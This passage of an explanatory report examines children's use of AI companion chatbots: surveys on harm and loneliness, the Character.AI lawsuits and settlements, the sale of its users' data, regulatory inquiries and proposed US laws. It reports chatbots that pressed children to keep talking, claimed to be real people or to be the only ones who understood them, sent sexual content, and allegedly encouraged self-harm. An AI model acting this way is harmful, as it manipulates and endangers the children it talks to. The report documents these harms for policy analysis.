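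The Australian 20% depends on what the researchers listed. The largest category was controlling behaviour (13%), which included a chatbot trying to keep a child talking when they wanted to stop (8%) and suggesting that only it understood them (5%). A child might not think of either as inappropriate, so a general question would miss some of these cases. But the researchers did not know whether the children who received sexual content had asked for it.

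Parents hear about only some of this. In the 2026 American survey, 33% of the children who had seen something unsuitable told a trusted adult about the most recent occasion. In Australia, 85% of parents whose child used an assistant knew about it, compared with 43% of those whose child used a companion. Herbert and colleagues recruited children through their parents and warn that some children may have hidden their use of companions, so actual use could be higher than reported.

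Counting incidents also misses harm that builds up slowly. Ofcom's discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), published on the same day as its survey, considers risks beyond individual harmful messages, according to Children of the Digital Age. A child who asks a chatbot to settle every quarrel with a friend may never receive a reply that breaks a rule, and would answer no to most of the questions in these surveys.

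### Whether chatbots make children lonely

Children who use AI more often are lonelier on average. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 47% of weekly users, 44% of monthly users, and 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. The 21-point gap between daily users and the least frequent group has a margin of error of roughly 8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in happiness was smaller, with daily users averaging 7.9 out of 10 and children who never used AI averaging 8.5.

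These figures measure AI use in general rather than companionship. The survey counted search summaries, image generators and writing assistants as AI, so a child who checked their grammar with AI every evening was a daily user. More relevantly, 45% of AI users who felt lonely at least sometimes had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never felt lonely.

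Surveys like this are cross-sectional, meaning they record each person's habits and feelings only once. One girl might start talking to a chatbot every night after her friends drop her, while another might drift away from her friends because she spends every night with a chatbot. Both would report using AI daily and feeling lonely, so the survey would count them identically, even though the chatbot caused the loneliness only in the second case.

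Age could also explain part of the link between AI use and loneliness. In the same survey, 30% of 16- and 17-year-olds used AI daily, compared with 17% of 9- to 12-year-olds. If older teenagers are also lonelier, some of the link would appear even if AI had no effect on anyone. Bullying or poor mental health could also lead to both loneliness and AI use. Common Sense Media acknowledges that its survey cannot separate these explanations.

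The Australian results fit the idea that some children look to chatbots for connection they lack elsewhere. Among children with a diagnosed mental health condition, 17% had used an AI companion, compared with 7% of children without a disability or diagnosis. The share was 8% among heterosexual teenagers and 27% among those who were not heterosexual or were still working out their sexuality, though the latter group had only 96 members. Herbert and colleagues suggest that teenagers in this smaller group may know few people like themselves offline. Chatbots are unlikely to have caused that isolation, but they could deepen it.

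A much larger survey by the polling company Gallup has the same limitation. It covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that a third had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. But 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if all of the other 7% used AI companions, nearly four in five companion users would still have such a friendship. A lack of close friends therefore can't explain most companion use, although people with friends can be lonely too. The sample also includes adults, so its percentages do not describe under-18s alone.

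The direction of causation matters for policy. If chatbots make children lonely, keeping children away from them should help. If lonely children seek them out, an age limit would remove a source of comfort without addressing their loneliness, and better crisis support inside the chatbot might do more good. A child could also turn to a chatbot out of loneliness and become lonelier by using it.

A longitudinal study, which questions the same children repeatedly, can show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Researchers would compare children who were equally lonely at the start and see whether those who used chatbots for company became lonelier than the rest. They would also compare children who started with similar chatbot use and see whether the lonelier ones came to use chatbots more. A change at home or school between rounds could still mislead them. Common Sense Media plans to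 repeat its AI survey with new groups of children, which will show whether use and loneliness rise across the population but not how any one child changes.

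## What the Character.AI lawsuits and the regulators add

The surveys are too small to detect the rarest and most serious harms. Only about 80 children in the Internet Matters sample had used Character.AI, so even if none of them had suffered a particular harm, the true rate among users could be almost 4%. The lawsuits American families have brought against the company since 2024 describe a few such cases in far more detail than a questionnaire could.

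### What the families alleged

Megan Garcia, of Orlando, Florida, filed the first suit in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide that February. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) against Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), its two founders and Google.

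The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised her allegations in its *Order* (2025). Setzer started using Character.AI in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters modelled on the television series *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were sexual. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. He also spent more time alone in his room and left his school basketball team. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but, not knowing about the app, blamed social media.

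Garcia argued that the product was defective because its characters stuttered, appeared to be typing and often insisted they were real people, and because the app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content. Her lawyers argued that a safer design was feasible at little or no extra cost. She also accused the company of failing to warn families. The app was rated suitable for ages 12 and over until August 2024, and she said she would have kept her son off it if she had known the dangers.

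In her account, the dependence was deliberate. Character Technologies earned subscription fees and used data from its users' conversations to hold their attention and improve its models. Google was a defendant because the founders had developed a similar chatbot there before leaving in 2021. Google had declined to release it, citing safety and fairness, but later supplied the start-up with computing power and rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal.

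Other families made similar claims. A.F. (2025), a Texas mother whose son is autistic, told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of A.F.* that she was the second person in the country to bring such a case. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes a suit alleging that a chatbot encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and presented killing his parents as a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. In September 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) announced three more suits in Colorado and New York, including one for the family of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta. These suits also alleged that the app's rating in Google's app store misled parents into thinking it was safe for 13-year-olds.

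### The free-speech defence and the 2025 ruling

The defendants asked the Florida court to dismiss Garcia's case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether the law would then allow the claims. The court's May 2025 order therefore contains no findings about what happened to Setzer.

The main defence was the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The defendants argued that users have a right to receive what Character.AI's characters produce, much as players have a right to the dialogue in a video game. Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights. But she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". (LLM is short for large language model.)

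Conway reasoned that speech expresses something. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through plot, characters and dialogue, so the defendants had to show that chatbots share whatever makes games expressive. She also drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes any expressive choice when an AI tool decides what to remove from a website. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage". She did not hold that it was unprotected, and the defendants could have raised the argument again with more evidence.

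Law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, called this part of the ruling plainly wrong. He argued that strings of words are speech by definition and that the open question is who is speaking. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, called the judge's analysis cursory. Their criticism has force, because a company that trains a model and approves its characters makes many choices about what the model will produce. But even if the output is speech, the company could still be liable for some of it, since free-speech law has never protected every harmful use of words.

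Conway's ruling on product liability may matter more for chatbot design. Courts do not usually treat ideas or words as products. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, and not from the ideas its characters expressed. Goldman called this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. A character that insists it is human is hard to classify, because Conway counted human mannerisms as a design choice but the insistence itself consists of words.

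Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring them. The Supreme Court weakened that argument a month later by upholding a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites, though it did not consider chatbots.

Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She allowed the others to proceed, including claims that Google had supplied a component of the product and had knowingly assisted Character Technologies.

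### How the cases ended

In January 2026 Garcia settled with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants had also settled four other cases. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case.

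The five cases settled without a ruling on whether a chatbot had caused a death or injury. The settlements don't establish that one did, since a company may settle to avoid a trial, a damaging verdict or the disclosure of its documents. At the time, other families were suing OpenAI, including the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. OpenAI denied that its product was responsible. These suits concern a general-purpose chatbot, which an age limit on companion apps would not cover.

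### What complaints add to surveys

A legal complaint can describe what happened to one child over months. Garcia's describes a boy who became attached to a character, withdrew from other activities and later received a diagnosis. That order of events is consistent with the chatbot having harmed him, whereas a survey taken on one day would have recorded only that he was distressed and used a chatbot. But the order of events doesn't rule out another cause, and Garcia's lawyers chose which events to include.

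Lawsuits can also uncover internal documents, though these cases ended before a trial could test them in public. The original complaint relies mainly on newspaper reports for its account of Google's safety concerns. It makes several of its claims about what the companies knew "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they expect evidence to support later. An internal study showing that the company knew its characters made teenagers dependent would be much stronger evidence.

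The complaints cannot show how common harm is. Users had downloaded Character.AI more than 10 million times by November 2024, according to the Florida order, but dividing five lawsuits by that number would not give a meaningful rate, because adults made many of the downloads and many families of harmed children never sue or never learn what their child was using. Even Setzer's therapist did not know about the app. Surveys are a better guide to how many children use chatbots for company. The complaints are useful as evidence of how badly such use might end and which features deserve attention.

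### Character.AI's under-18 rule

In late October 2025 Character.AI announced that by 25 November it would identify users under 18 and stop them from having open-ended conversations with its characters. They could stay on the platform, and the company planned to build a separate experience for them. It called these steps "more conservative than our peers", Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

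Matthew Bergman, one of the families' lawyers, said in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that he had not seen a company take responsibility like this in 30 years of litigation. But Nolan reported that the families' lawyers also worried about how the company would enforce the age limit, and about what would happen to children who were suddenly cut off from a character they had become dependent on.

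There is little evidence of the rule's effect. When the company came up for sale a year later, about 2.1 million of its 21 million American accounts still belonged to registered minors. Those accounts may be dormant or limited to the features still open to children, so the figure doesn't show that the rule failed. It also leaves out children who registered as adults. Measuring the effect would require following former users to see where they went.

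### The bankruptcy and the children's data

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would close the platform if it could not find a suitable buyer. It did not say how much of the trouble came from the lawsuits or from losing its under-18 users, so the bankruptcy is weak evidence that a companion business cannot survive without children.

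Character.AI chose a $10 million offer from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bid for its platform. The bidder had existed for one day, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. The judge approved the opening bid on condition that Character.AI name the backer, which was the investment firm Octave Advisors, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

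The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale. In *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office objected that the sale included private chat histories without safeguards for the people who wrote them. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the data also included IP addresses and the risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged. The proposed agreement did not restrict how the buyer could use or resell the data. The attorneys general asked the court to at least exclude children's conversations.

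The final terms partly achieved that. Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, and Character.AI said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would not receive under-18 users' accounts or data. Chat histories would transfer for adults so that adults could keep using the service. The sale still needed court approval. A hearing was set for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of that month.

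The exclusion may not cover children who registered as adults, unless the company had worked out their real age. It also may not cover the earlier chats of someone who confided in a character at 16 and has since turned 18, because they no longer have an under-18 account. The attorneys general had objected specifically to selling chats that users wrote as minors. The announcement doesn't specify whether the company will delete the children's data it excludes from the sale.

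### The American and Australian inquiries

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children. The seven were Alphabet (Google's parent), Character Technologies, Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Between them they ran all three chatbots that Internet Matters had tested.

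The FTC asked how the companies make money from keeping users engaged, approve characters, and measure harm before and after release. It also asked how they enforce age limits, what they tell parents, and what they do with the contents of conversations. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the agency used here, lets it demand information for a broad study without a specific law enforcement purpose. The orders therefore did not accuse any company of breaking the law, although the agency can bring cases separately.

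The companies' answers to the FTC could fill the gap that the lawsuits and surveys leave, because only the companies can count what happens across all their users. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discussed suicide in a given week, according to JURIST. That is 0.15% of users of all ages. The figure does not show that ChatGPT harmed them, but a survey of 1,000 children could not reliably measure such a small share. The FTC set no date for publishing results in its announcement, and its earlier study of social media and video services took almost four years.

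In October 2025, Australia's eSafety regulator sent legal notices to the companies behind the companion apps Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, requiring them to explain how they protected children from sexual conversations and from encouragement of suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Companies that did not answer risked fines of up to A$825,000 a day. Like the FTC's orders, the notices were demands for information, not findings that anyone had broken the law. Character Technologies was the only company to receive both an eSafety notice and an FTC order.

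eSafety also had enforceable rules on the way. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require chatbot providers to keep sexual and self-harm material from children, with age checks where the risk calls for them. The penalties can reach A$49.5 million. The codes cover content, not attachment.

Character.AI announced its under-18 rule six days after eSafety sent its notices, while it was also facing the lawsuits and the FTC's inquiry. The timing suggests that outside pressure mattered, but does not show which source was decisive.

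### The gap in the UK's Online Safety Act

Internet Matters complained in 2025 that it was unclear how the Online Safety Act applied to chatbots. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for search engines and services where users see what others post. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, had explained in November 2024 that it covers a chatbot if users can share its characters or output with one another, if it searches several websites or databases, or if it can produce pornography.

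The Act covers Character.AI because users create characters for others to talk to, and it covers ChatGPT at least when it searches the web. But an app can fall outside the Act if it only generates its own replies to one user in private and does not produce pornography. A companion app that a child regularly confides in could therefore be exempt from duties that apply to a search engine.

In February 2026 the government announced that it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. These duties would cover a chatbot that encouraged suicide, because encouraging suicide is a crime, but not one that told a lonely 13-year-old it missed her whenever she logged off. Separate duties in the Act protect children from legal but harmful material, and in May 2026 Internet Matters was still asking the government to extend them to every chatbot. Those duties also deal mainly with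 harmful content rather than children's attachment to chatbots. Ofcom's discussion paper on AI companions in November 2026 considered wider risks, but it places no duties on companies.

### Restricting access or requiring safeguards

American lawmakers have tried both approaches. The table classes each measure by its main requirement.

| Measure | Main requirement | Model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
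| SB 243, California | Crisis procedures for all users; reminders and limits on sexual content for known minors | Safeguards | In force since January 2026 |
| AB 1064, California | No companion chatbots for children unless they are not foreseeably capable of specified harms | Restricted access, with an exception for safe products | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| GUARD Act, federal | Age verification for chatbot users and no AI companions for minors | Restricted access | Introduced in October 2025; not law by June 2026 |
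| SAFE KIDS Act, federal | Child safety, privacy and parental control requirements for chatbot providers | Safeguards | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Kim–Husted bill, federal | Parental safeguards; no romantic interactions with children or encouragement of self-harm | Safeguards | Introduced in July 2026 |

SB 243 requires companies to publish a procedure for responding to suicidal users. When a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Families can sue over violations. Many of these duties depend on the company knowing the user's age, so a child who claims to be 18 may never receive the reminders. The reminders also may not help much, since Common Sense Media's testers soon stopped noticing a similar message on Character.AI.

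AB 1064, which Common Sense Media sponsored, would have gone much further. Its exception for safe products would have been hard to qualify for, because a company can rarely guarantee that a language model cannot produce a harmful reply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought its restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using these products. He signed SB 243 on the same day.

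The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced, would ban AI companions for minors. It defines a companion as a chatbot whose design encourages simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. California's SB 243 instead covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs. That wording could more easily apply to ChatGPT, so the GUARD Act, though stricter, might cover less use of chatbots for companionship.

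Senators favoured safeguards in later bills. *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, which responds partly to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support. A month later, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed a ban on romantic interactions (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026), which would restrict a feature rather than a child's access to the whole product.

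PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (June 2026) described states as acting where Congress had not. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August and warned that a patchwork of laws would be hard for companies to follow and would not protect children well. That month a Senate committee approved four proposals covering addictive design and chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless".

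Conway left open whether chatbot output is protected speech, and the answer could affect which of these laws survive. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors because games are protected speech. If courts treat chatbot output the same way, a ban on companions for under-18s would face a similar challenge. Requirements to check whether users are in crisis or to disclose that a chatbot is not human would probably be easier to defend, because they leave children free to use the product.
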